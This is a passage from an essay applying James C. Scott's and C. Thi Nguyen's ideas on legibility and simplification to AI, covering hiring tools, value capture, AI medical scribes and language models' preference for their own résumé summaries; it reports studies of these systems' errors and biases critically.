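The welfare agency is closest to Scott's cases. A pensioner cannot take her claim to a competitor, and an agency that wrongly refuses her will see its spending fall, whereas the foresters' mistakes left them short of timber. Even the resistance to the Smartcards came largely from officials rather than claimants. It is less clear how much it matters that the agency lacks the ideology Scott describes. An agency that only wants savings might abandon a system that doesn't produce any, whereas Nyerere's planners would have kept a failing one.

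A consumer app usually has the least power to hurt anyone. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about the advertising categories Facebook assigned to its users. Thirteen percent said the categories described them very accurately and 46 percent somewhat accurately, while 27 percent felt misrepresented and 11 percent had no categories. Rinehart, who is white, found that Facebook had assigned him the category "African-American multicultural affinity".

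Such a mistake usually results in an irrelevant advertisement. But landlords could use Facebook's tools to limit who saw their housing ads by traits such as sex, religion or national origin, and in 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a lawsuit and agreed to change the system. People who missed an apartment ad because they had been put in the wrong category had no way of knowing, and could not have avoided the problem by deleting the app.

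Even an ordinary app is hard for some people to leave. Alkhatib borrows the anthropologist David Graeber's point that players can leave a game at any time. A president suspended from Twitter can publish a statement elsewhere, but someone who finds all her customers through the platform may lose her income. The same software can meet Scott's conditions for some users and not others.

Software is also much easier to change than a forest. The foresters' mistake took about a century to show, while a company can correct a model in an afternoon. That should help, and sometimes does. Alkhatib is more pessimistic in *AI Kremlinology*, because once an outside researcher documents an error, the company can patch that particular error within an hour or so, leaving the researcher with an account of a system that no longer exists.

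Unlike spruce trees, people can adapt to bad systems. Horning expects new local know-how to grow up around AI, as people learn what it cannot handle and quietly deal with those cases themselves. This would reduce the harm but also hide it. Suppose a clinic's software books ten patients in every hundred for the wrong day, and a receptionist who knows the patients catches nine of them. The manager's records accurately show one error in a hundred but leave out the receptionist's corrections, so the manager decides that the software hardly needs watching and cuts the receptionist's job. The clinic then gets ten errors in a hundred.

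### Whether competition corrects the errors

DeLong complains that Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning, had already made Scott's central argument. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in pieces scattered among people on the spot, and that no planning board could collect it. He thought markets work better because they let those people act on what they know.

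Scott did not want to side with Hayek, and he insists that his conclusions apply as much to markets that standardize as to bureaucrats who do. He says large firms also try to eliminate practical knowledge, because when only the workers know how a job is done, it is hard to discipline them or take the profit from their knowledge.

DeLong calls this claim "at best undemonstrated". He finds practical knowledge throughout modern capitalism, from the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan to the experience that airline pilots acquire in simulators. Firms that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail, he says, and competitors that value skill replace them. He also defends the rubbery tomato that breeders developed for machine picking. It has little flavor, but people buy it because it is cheap.

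The tomato is a good test because breeders altered it to suit a machine, and the people who gave up flavor got a lower price in return. Job applicants get no similar benefit. Employers buy the hiring tools, so competition between toolmakers should correct errors that cost employers money, but errors that harm only applicants could last a long time.

Competition can also lead everyone to adopt the same simplification. Suppose that five employers in a town each wrongly turn down 30 percent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five turn down a suitable person is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent. Of every thousand suitable people who apply to all five employers, two or three are rejected by all of them.

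Now suppose all five buy the same tool, and it also wrongly rejects 30 percent. Since it rejects the same people each time, 300 in every thousand are turned down by all five employers. No employer makes more mistakes than before, so none will find anything wrong in its own figures.

The contrast is exaggerated. Recruiters share some prejudices, so their mistakes are always somewhat related, and five employers are unlikely to set up a tool in exactly the same way. DeLong could add that a sixth employer would do very well by hiring the 300, which is true if it can recognize them. To do so, it would need recruiters who can still judge applicants without the tool, and they may be hard to find once the other employers have stopped training them.

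### Criticisms of Scott

DeLong wonders why Scott's book opens with German forestry rather than English farming. About a century earlier, English farmers had used systematic experiments to find out which rotations and nutrients gave the best sustainable yield. The complaint is fair, because DeLong reads Scott as saying that centrally planned schemes will nearly always fail, and nobody can tell from a collection of failures how often schemes fail.

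Scott's defenders can reply that he promised in his subtitle to explain only how "certain schemes" failed, and that his four conditions identify which schemes are in danger. Farmers who try a crop rotation can also watch the results in the field, while officials in the capital cannot. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes Scott's argument more modest.

Anyone who cites Scott against a new AI system has to show that his conditions hold, not just that the system simplifies.

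Critics also say he neglects standardization that worked, such as the Smartcards. Henry Farrell's essay and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* both argue that large-scale coordination depends on simplification.

Scott accepts much of this. He admits that people gladly gave up scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river, and that nobody with matches needs to know how to use a flint. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) therefore interprets him as opposing authoritarianism rather than science, and as wanting the people affected by a policy to help design it. People who took up matches could see that they were better and were free to go back to flint, but the Tanzanian farmers had no such choice.

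The charge that Scott gives little guidance on when to stop simplifying is harder to answer. He offers some rules of thumb at the end of the book: taking small steps, preferring steps that can be undone, expecting surprises, and leaving room for people to improve on the plan. A pension office that followed them would try fingerprint checks in a few villages first and let the clerk override the scanner. But the office couldn't use these rules to decide how much fraud it should accept to avoid turning away one genuine pensioner.

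It can also be unclear what a scheme's own standard of success is. Soviet collectivization was a disaster for farming, and Scott thinks the high estimates of the deaths, around ten million, have become more credible. Yet he observes that collectivization let the state choose the crops, fix rural wages, take much of the grain and break the peasants' political power. If Stalin wanted those things more than a good harvest, the scheme succeeded by his standard. An employer might similarly accept somewhat worse work in exchange for staff who are easier to replace. Scott can show such an employer how losing practical knowledge will harm the work, but the employer may already have decided to accept that harm.

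## The case that it wrongs people even when it works

Scott's argument depends on something going wrong. Suppose instead that the home-care agency gets nearly everything right. Its form now has a line for walks to the mailbox, honest aides get their pay on time, fraud has fallen, and Mr. Pruitt is in better health. Some philosophers think the agency could still be wronging him. To wrong someone is to do something he could fairly complain about, whether or not it leaves him worse off. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her, even if she never finds out and he never uses what he read.

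Mr. Pruitt might object that he has started to care about whatever the form measures, that he has become more predictable, or just that an agency knows him so thoroughly.

### When a score replaces a value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a European vacation that a relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just much clearer than the value of either.

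He calls this *value capture*. A person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming spends time in a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. Her values have been captured if she takes on that version unaltered and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life. She can use a number without being captured if she still decides how much weight to give it. For example, someone who wants to practice immigration law may check law school rankings because a famous school would give her influence, but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches what she needs.

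People can find it hard to notice their own capture. An academic may sincerely say he wants to understand the world while judging his papers by how often other people cite them. Nguyen (2026) says in *The Score*, a book for general readers, that something like this happened to him. He went into philosophy to ask whether morality is objective and whether beauty is real, then spent years writing narrow articles for highly ranked journals and became so miserable that he considered quitting. The rankings had no official authority and came from two websites that summarized surveys of a few people's opinions.

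His best-documented case is the ranking of American law schools by U.S. News & World Report, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, applicants had to think about what they wanted, because some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor neighborhoods. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions the sociologists read seemed to assume that they should attend the highest-ranked school they could. Some of this was ordinary self-interest, since employers read the rankings too, and a student who picks a school for the job prospects hasn't necessarily changed her values. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a slightly cleaner example. Its committee published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed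 over the ranking, although nobody had attached a reward to it. (Embarrassment may be a penalty, of course.)

### Why a better score doesn't solve it

Nguyen argues in *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that measuring better things can only help so much. He gives every student essay several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. In the comments, he can refer to a conversation in class, and he can judge a future nurse on the practical use of her ideas and a future journalist on his prose. But a dean who wasn't in the room may not understand the comments and can't average a thousand of them. The dean can average the grades, because a grade means roughly the same thing to people who have never met the student.

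A measure is *portable* if strangers in different places can use it. Whoever makes it portable has to remove anything that only makes sense to people who share a background, so the loss of context is deliberate. The rules for producing the number also have to be simple enough for any trained employee to follow. That is why the law uses a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 percent, although some people are unfit to drive below it and others are still fit above it.

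Land measurement shows what is lost in the trade. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough to support an average family. Suppose a family could live on 40 acres in a river valley but needed 150 on a dry hillside. If a king rewarded two soldiers, one with land in the valley and the other with land on the hillside, giving them a hide each would treat them equally, but giving them 60 acres each would leave the first comfortable and the second hungry. However, only someone who knew the soil, the game and the droughts could say how big a hide was, whereas a clerk in the capital could check acres from his desk.

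Adding a notes box doesn't restore the context. Nguyen's university has one next to each grade, but what he writes there rarely reaches decision-makers, because the system adds up only the standard fields. Dolores could have explained the mailbox in a notes box, but an agency comparing thousands of clients would still have counted refused baths unless someone, or some software, read her explanation.

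Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that this is true only of data about many people from many settings, and that data about one person in one setting can keep its context. He is right about some data, such as a diabetic's own log of meals and blood sugar, because she can remember that a high reading came after a wedding. But institutions usually collect data to compare people, and then Nguyen's point applies.

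The objection also applies when people choose their own measures. Amplify Partners argued that legibility works when the people affected can negotiate it. Nguyen describes (with some details changed) how humanities departments at his university agreed to press for 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent rise in the representation of people of color. He also wanted more creative hires, but a changing group of faculty representatives couldn't have tracked creativity from year to year. The agreed goals left out some of what people wanted, even though everyone had a say.

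Some things lose very little when they are made legible. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from *The Score*, Nguyen gives the example of antibiotics, which work on most human bodies in most places. A laboratory can check their effect by looking for bacteria. Health is different because it depends partly on what a person wants to do. A sprinter may accept pain at sixty for a medal in two years, while somebody else mainly wants to walk without pain in old age. Any single measure of a healthy knee would have to favor one of these goals over the other, and people who see only the number in a table may not realize that somebody made that choice.

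### Does consent settle it?

Defenders can reply that John and Shelley chose to buy their Fitbits. People buy them because they want a push, and a tool that helps someone do what she has resolved to do seems to add to her freedom.

Nguyen accepts that capture is often voluntary, but he thinks the harm comes from the values people end up with, whether or not they agreed to them. He compares this consent to clicking through a software license, where the user accepts the whole package and has no say over the details. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people find out what suits them by trying a goal, noticing whether they are engaged or bored, and adjusting it. Somebody who adopts a score as it stands skips this adjustment. Nguyen made such an adjustment himself after he took up rock climbing. He first tried ever harder climbs, as the sport's grading system encourages,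 and was wretched. He was much happier once he started looking for moderate climbs that he could do gracefully.

This reply makes his position more modest than it may look. An earlier version of his paper argued that value capture violates people's autonomy, but he dropped that argument because everyone gets values from other people and he couldn't say which ways of getting them were bad. He remains undecided about autonomy, and instead argues that people live better when their values fit them. That is a claim about welfare, so strictly speaking it identifies a harm that the system's operator may have failed to count, not a wrong that remains after all the harms and benefits have been weighed. A defender of the system can accept the claim and ask how large the harm is.

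The loss isn't always large. Someone who used to spend every evening on the sofa may have no rich idea of exercise to lose, and the extra walking will probably do her good. In *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, a commentary on Nguyen's book, Jared Henderson recalls that he and his wife looked at figures on maternal health and infant mortality when they chose a hospital for a birth. Nguyen thinks shared targets are worth the loss for climate change and vaccination. A summary of the book by the podcast 99% Invisible includes his story about police in New York. In it, counting arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption, but officers then learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Nguyen admits that he learned this from a television drama, so it illustrates the tradeoff without being much evidence for it.

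Nguyen would have to show that people would have found values that suited them better without the score, and that they lose more by missing those values than they gain from the walking. Stories can't show this, because nobody knows how John and Shelley would have spent the vacation without trackers on their wrists. His case is stronger when people can't opt out of being measured. Unlike a player, who can quit a game whenever she likes, an employee may lose her job if she ignores her targets.

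The argument also covers fewer systems than it seems to. If an agency sent Mr. Pruitt a weekly score for completed tasks, the score might well change what he wanted from a morning. The Andhra Pradesh card readers showed whether a woman's fingerprint matched, and it is hard to imagine her reorganizing her life around that.

### Learning to be predictable

Someone can keep all her own values and still become easier to predict. In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, the political scientist José Marichal (2025) argues that people are accepting this in exchange for convenience. He compares the exchange to the social contract, the idea that people accept a government's power in return for benefits such as safety. In his account, people who face endless things to read and watch relieve their "anxiety of choice" by letting a platform choose for them. In return they give up "curational autonomy",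 roughly the power to decide for themselves what to pay attention to.

A company that predicts its users' behavior poorly can collect more data, which helps if its model lacked information. If the users are simply changeable, the company can still improve its predictions by making their behavior more regular. Suppose a woman watches crime dramas on seven nights in ten. A service that predicts a crime drama every night is right 70 percent of the time. If it fills her screen with crime dramas until she watches them nine nights in ten, the same prediction is right 90 percent of the time, though the service has learned nothing new about her. Computer scientists have built formal models of such effects. Marichal thinks companies have a reason to do this, since advertisers will pay more for customers whose behavior is predictable.

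In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger reverse Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. They ask in which settings people behave so much like simple machines that an observer could not tell them apart. One of their main examples is the "I agree" button. Hardly anyone reads the terms, and doing so would be a waste of time, because they are long and the user can't change them. The user clicks when the button appears, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. Each click is reasonable, but Frischmann and Selinger worry that thousands of them weaken the habit of stopping to think, particularly if designers build homes, cars and workplaces to work the same way.

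There is older evidence that people change in response to how others classify them. In *Making Up People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking writes that after a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970, more and more unhappy people started to show the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. The psychiatrists changed their account of the disorder to match, which gave later patients a new description to fit. Hacking calls this a *looping effect*.

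His work supports only half of what Marichal needs to show. It suggests that classifying people changes them, but the patients didn't settle into their category. They kept changing, and the experts had to keep up. People can also take over a label, as gay people did with a category doctors had used for a disorder. And since psychiatrists classified people without computers, this evidence counts against classification in general, not machines in particular.

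Machines may still make a difference by hiding the category from the people in it. A patient can look up her diagnosis, argue with it or meet others who share it. Marichal told Justin Hendrix (2026), in *How to Become an Algorithmic Problem*, that Netflix sorts its users into something like 2,000 clusters, and that he has no idea who else is in his or what the criteria are. A viewer can't embrace or reject a category she has never heard of, so it can affect her only through what the service shows her. That makes it harder for her to push back, and so perhaps easier for the company to keep her in that category.

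Marichal acknowledges that users choose part of this. His best answer to the objection that they choose freely is that some of the harm falls on other people. He compares a culture that gives everyone what they already like to factory farming, which produces cheap meat for the buyer and antibiotic-resistant bacteria for everybody. If people who never encounter anything unfamiliar also become worse at dealing with fellow citizens who disagree with them, a user's consent doesn't cover that harm, because she can't consent on her neighbors' behalf.

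But the evidence for this is thin. Marichal cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 86 percent of people got news on digital devices and 54 percent got it from social media at least sometimes. These figures show that people use the platforms, not that their tastes or opinions have narrowed. Any narrowing also has to be measured against what people would have had without the platforms. A teenager in a small town with three radio stations also heard music chosen by other people, and she had far less to choose from.

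Predictability isn't bad in itself, either. Mr. Pruitt is glad that Dolores arrives at nine every day, and people value friends who predictably keep their promises. Marichal, Frischmann and Selinger are presumably worried that people will lose the ability to act differently when they have a reason to. To argue that this loss outweighs a real gain, they would have to show that the system causes it and that it extends to the rest of a person's life. Suppose an app plans a diabetic's meals, and she eats the same dull breakfast every day and lives ten years longer. She has given up very little if she can still change her mind about her job, her friends and how she votes. Experiments on how people present themselves to an AI judge are relevant to whether the system causes the loss, but much less so to whether the loss extends to the rest of life.

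### A right not to be fully known

The third complaint applies even if Mr. Pruitt doesn't change at all. In *Poetics of Relation* (1990), the Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant claimed that everyone has a right to *opacity*, meaning a right not to be fully known or classified. Writing about colonialism, he noted that the French word for understanding, *comprendre*, contains the word for taking, and he thought that Europeans had often accepted other peoples only after measuring them against a European scale. In his view, people can live together, work together and like one another without understanding one another in this way.

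Glissant thought a right to be different did not go far enough. An official can respect difference by adding another box to the form, but the people who tick it still have to describe themselves in terms that let the official compare them with everyone else. A right to opacity would let them leave some things unexplained. Glissant was not writing about databases, though, and he gives officials little help in deciding what people should be allowed to leave unexplained.

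The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes a version of this argument that is easier to apply. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), she accepts that software can compute a description of a person, but argues that it can always compute several, depending on which data its designers use and what they ask it to predict. Nobody should therefore treat one of them as the truth about who that person is. A model of refused baths might classify Mr. Pruitt as a man who is declining care, while a model of how far he walks might classify him as recovering, and both could be accurate.

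If two models each make a correct yes-or-no prediction for 90 clients in 100, they can still disagree about as many as 20, because each may be wrong about a different ten. The outcome for those 20 people then depends on which model the agency happened to buy, which supports Hildebrandt's argument. She wants the law to require users of such models to try other ways of modeling the same people, and to let the people affected contest the result. Courts already do something similar when they hear two accounts of the same act before deciding whether it was theft.

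Maria Brincker, in *Privacy in public and the contextual conditions of agency*, gives a more practical reason for wanting some opacity. To act on purpose, people need a rough idea of what will follow, including who will find out. Someone in a nightclub can see who is there and behave accordingly. But if a camera identifies her, she can't know who will find out, because strangers may use the recording years later for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Brincker also criticizes legal tests based on whether a person could reasonably expect privacy, because people stop expecting it once surveillance is normal, and the tests then protect them less.

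People have always classified one another, and Mr. Pruitt's neighbors probably know more about him than any agency does. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a published response to Nguyen's essay, makes the related point that some sorting of people into groups is necessary. Brincker's argument suggests that neighbors differ from agencies because Mr. Pruitt knows who his neighbors are, roughly what they know, and some things about them too. This gives him some protection, though people have left villages to get away from their neighbors' attention.

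The most serious objection is that opacity protects people who exploit or neglect others. The Field Assistant in Andhra Pradesh needed it to collect a woman's wages without her knowledge. An aide who neglects a client is also least likely to be caught in a house that nobody looks into. If everyone has a right to opacity, as Glissant says, then so do they. Hildebrandt's version handles this problem better because it restricts how institutions use a record without forbidding them to keep one. The state could still record who worked, and the woman and the Field Assistant could both dispute the record. But disputes take time and staff, and an ambulance dispatcher can't consider several descriptions of the same address.

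Defenders of a right to opacity also have to say how strong it is. If no gain in welfare could override it, it seems to rule out the Smartcards, which most of their users preferred to the old system. It would be odd to protect a widow's opacity by letting an official steal from her. She could waive the right, but if she would otherwise get no pension, her agreement mainly shows that she needs the money. If large gains can override the right, neither Glissant nor Hildebrandt offers a way to work out how large they must be.

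The right is easiest to defend against an institution that wants to know more than its job requires. A pension office has to know that the widow at the counter is the person on its list, and a fingerprint is enough for that. If it later studies her withdrawals to guess how she spends her days, it can't justify this by pointing to the theft it prevented, because the fingerprint check was enough to prevent it.

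## Does more capable AI ask less of people?

Dolores had to pick "refused" from a menu because her agency's software couldn't interpret sentences. More capable software might not need the menu. She could tell her phone that Mr. Pruitt had slept badly, had chosen a walk to the mailbox over a shower, and was chewing on one side, and a program could work out what the payroll office, the nurse and the state each needed to know.

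The more hopeful writers on legibility generalize from cases like this. They think people had to fit themselves into forms because machines could not follow ordinary speech or take account of context, and that much of the conflict will go away now that machines can. The explanation also roughly works for paper forms, which are far older than computers, because an office can't read ten million letters. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) argues similarly that office workers typed for forty years because computers needed structured text, not because typing helped anyone think. Hua expects the work to shift from producing text to checking what a machine has produced, so even on this account people still have to do some work for the machine.

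### Thin and thick description

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by computer scientists and humanities scholars, states the position best. It argues that institutions keep missing what matters to people because they rely on *thin description*, a standard record stripped of context. *Thick description*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for what he thought his field should produce, keeps the context that gives an act its meaning. A thin description of a thumbs-up gives the position of the hand, while a thick one explains whether the gesture was friendly or, as it can be in parts of the Middle East and Africa, an insult.

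Gross domestic product is thin in this sense. It reduces a country's economic activity to one figure, which can show whether the economy is growing but not what it means to a family to choose a home. Kommers and colleagues contrast it with Bronisław Malinowski's study of the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Anyone who recorded only the goods would have found the voyages senseless. Malinowski explained that the objects stood for achievement and social standing, as a Super Bowl trophy does.

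How thin a record is depends on how much context it preserves, not just on whether it uses numbers. "Bathing, refused" is in words but is about as thin as a record can get, while several numbers together can preserve some context.

Nguyen said that a dean can average a thousand grades but not a thousand paragraphs of comments. Kommers and colleagues answer that a language model can read the comments. Large institutions used thin descriptions because only trained people could write or interpret thick ones, and no hospital could employ enough anthropologists to do this. So hospitals count days in bed and readmissions, and miss much of what happens to patients' families and jobs. If language models can do even part of the interpreting, institutions will less often have to choose between keeping rich records and covering large numbers of people.

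The group names five difficulties, and an agency that tried this with Mr. Pruitt would meet all of them. His walk mattered because he had not managed it since spring, and a model could not learn that from background variables such as age and diagnosis. The walk also has more than one reasonable interpretation. Dolores may see progress where a nurse sees a risk of falling, and Kommers and colleagues want systems to keep both views. They want his own account as well as an expert's, since a gambler who talks of "hitting it big" and a researcher who talks of "sparse rewards" both know something about slot machines. They separate what an experience means from how much it means, so a rating of the walk from one to ten would leave out most of what it meant to him. Finally, meanings change, partly because somebody is measuring them, so if the agency's model starts to praise his walks, he may end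 up walking to please the agency.

Their practical suggestion is more modest than the argument for it. To count something in a large amount of text, social scientists write a "code", a set of instructions for scoring the text. For example, a code might describe how people punctuate when they are furious and score each post from 0 (no sign of this) to 3 (a strong sign). Kommers and colleagues propose that a language model write and apply a new code for each situation as it arises, while professional coders check a sample.

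But the model still turns a thick description into a number, which is what the dean wanted. That number may well be better than a count of refused baths, since the model processed the explanation first. It may also be harder to question, because an agency has no fixed scale to publish if its model invents one for each occasion. Kommers and colleagues concede that a system could claim to free people from standardization while only making it "harder to discern". They also worry that, if such systems succeed, a government could interpret everybody's personal data automatically and do the work of the spies and informers in George Orwell's *1984* without hiring any.

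### What AI scribes save

The best evidence on whether such software eases anyone's burden comes from medicine. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Patients already spoke in ordinary sentences, and the doctor had to turn what they said into a record, often typing while they spoke. Trials of AI scribes therefore mostly measure what happens when software takes over that job.

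*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5 percent. Doctors with DAX Copilot cut theirs by 1.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages cover every visit, but the doctors used a scribe in only about three visits in ten. If Nabla's whole reduction came from those visits, it cut the time spent on their notes by roughly a third.

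That is still far from the 69 percent that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports for simulated visits. Real doctors have habits, get interrupted, and see patients who don't follow a script.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin with heavier use. Sixty-six clinicians started using a scribe in three waves, in random order, and used it for a median of 71 percent of notes. They spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. Their work outside working hours also seemed to fall, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed a few extreme values. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports little effect on after-hours work among 160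 clinicians, although that trial compared two scribes and had no group without one.

Doctors in these trials generally reported less exhaustion, but the time saved may not be the main reason. Rebecca Mishuris was senior author of a non-randomized study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, she says the time savings are probably too small to explain the drop in burnout. A plausible alternative is that scribes free up clinicians' attention. The ten Wisconsin clinicians who gave interviews said they concentrated more on the patient and had less to keep in mind. Patients noticed too, but only 20 of the 856 invited took part, and people who like their doctor may be more likely to volunteer.

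This supports the hopeful position. Someone who had spent years relaying information between patients and a database could do less of that work and felt better.

### What scribes get wrong

Notes drafted by AI scribes contain mistakes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot in the summer of 2024 in which doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts of their own notes. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented information in 11.5 percent, and real statements that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3 percent. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. In 5.3 percent of the drafts, the doctor found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

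It is less certain that anyone would correct the error. In the same pilot, doctors left 14.9 percent of the 960 notes with editing data exactly as the software wrote them. If serious errors were equally common in those unedited notes, about eight notes in a thousand would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true figure might be lower, since doctors presumably leave good notes alone, but a doctor who edits a note can still miss a serious error in it.

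Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved, each on two simulated consultations. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that these were 2024 products, that newer ones are better, and that every serious clinic expects its doctors to check the notes. The first two points are fair and also apply to Taylor's figures, but the third depends on doctors actually checking the notes.

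People also make mistakes in notes, so it is useful to compare AI notes with theirs. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a study in the American Veterans Health Administration in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI tools and 18 people on five standard cases and rated the AI notes lower. In Wisconsin, the AI notes scored 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a language model did the scoring, and it may not be a reliable judge of text that another language model wrote.

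### What else goes into the record

A form collects only the answers to its questions, while an AI scribe records the whole visit and then filters it. KFF Health News describes a scribe that leaves out small talk but keeps relevant details such as a relative's recent cancer diagnosis, as a good doctor often would. But the software has to record the small talk before it can discard it, and the relative never agreed to have the diagnosis recorded. Mr. Pruitt's remarks about his late wife's birthday might be small talk or a sign of grief, and the scribe's designers have to guess which. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system where more than 7,000 doctors used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. In Wisconsin only 22 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, declined, which could mean that they trusted the system or that few people like to say no to a doctor.

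The scribe misses whatever nobody says aloud. The commentator Topaz told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that this includes nonverbal cues and anything a doctor notices during an examination but doesn't mention. Doctors can fix this by saying more aloud. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed primary care doctors. They say that scribes turn note-taking from a private task into a "public performance", in which the doctor narrates the visit as it happens and adapts the wording for precision.

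Agre would have called this capture. The doctor now speaks the information the computer needs instead of typing it, so the patient hears things that used to go only in the notes. Many patients may like that, as the Wisconsin patients said they got clearer explanations. But a doctor who suspects something frightening might prefer not to mention it until the test results are back.

The thin record also remains. Afshar and Baumann had professional coders compare 6,110 notes with the final billing diagnoses, which come from a fixed international list. Notes written with the scribe matched them better, scoring 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes that people wrote alone. A closer match helps the hospital get paid, but it also means that the free conversation ended up fitting the standard categories more closely. The hospital also can't be sure how the conversion works. Afshar and Baumann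 warn that the vendor can change the tool without notice, so the scribe in week 15 may not work as it did in week 2. They built their own monitoring to catch such changes, which a patient can't do.

### Free text with a preferred style

Hiring offers a more direct test of whether people can describe themselves however they like. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had a model write a new one of ordinary length from the rest of the résumé. Then they showed the same model both summaries in random order and asked it to choose the stronger.

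Xu and colleagues measured bias as the difference between how often a model chose its own version and how often it chose the person's. A model that chose its own 91 times in 100 and the person's 9 times would score 82 percent. After they adjusted for features of the writing such as vocabulary and tone, the five largest models scored between 67 and 82 percent.

To check whether the machine's summaries were better in ways the adjustment missed, the researchers asked 18 people to compare samples without telling them who had written what. The three models tested this way still tended to choose their own summaries, even when the people preferred the human one. The check was fairly small, with each rater seeing only 30 pairs, but it makes quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. The models were much less consistent about one another's writing, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries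 over its own.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates entered twice, once with each kind of summary, and a model chose four of the ten entries. Entries with the model's own summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the widest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Real candidates differ in experience, so style should matter less among them than between two entries from the same person. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may not have exactly the same bias.

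Two cheap remedies helped. The researchers told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, or else let two much smaller models vote alongside the large one:

| Judging model | Bias at first | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote did best, but the small models may show little bias partly because they are poor judges of writing. If so, an employer would be accepting some randomness in exchange for fairness.

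A drop-down menu is crude, but it shows applicants what the employer will accept. Applicants who write their own summaries may not know they have left out something the employer wants. Once they realize this, their best move is to have a language model write the summary. Xu and colleagues expect that over many rounds of hiring, the style of the dominant models could become entrenched. Everyone would then be describing themselves in a standard form again. This effect is separate from any changes people make to themselves because they think an AI is judging them.

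### Making institutions conform

Even if AI systems still work better with tidy input, the person at the counter doesn't have to be the one who tidies it. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) tested how well AI systems deal with public services in 166 countries. They asked four chatbots ordinary questions a resident might have about 20 services, such as "How do I renew my ID?", and sent AI agents to find the official page for getting a birth certificate. In every country, rich or poor, the systems were better at describing services than at reaching them. The researchers scored the chatbots' answers for being specific and citing official sources, not directly for correctness, because checking the real rules for every service in every country would have been too much work.

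Jordan and colleagues advise governments to publish clear, structured information, use consistent terms, spell out who is eligible, and build websites with stable addresses that an AI agent can navigate. Under this advice, the institution has to make itself legible, which reverses the pattern MacIver observed, in which the weaker party usually adapts to the stronger. A widow could ask about her pension in her own words. In poorer countries, many people already rely on a cybercafé employee or another broker to deal with official websites, and an AI system might do this for people who have no broker or can't afford one.

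A government that spells out its eligibility rules for software also spells them out for people, so she could hold the pension office to them. But she may never see them. Jordan and colleagues cite a Pew finding that people click on a source inside an AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. Chatbots also tend to describe services less well in countries whose main language is scarce online, and no government can change that quickly.

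However good the information, she still has to prove who she is before the office pays.

### Categories nobody can see

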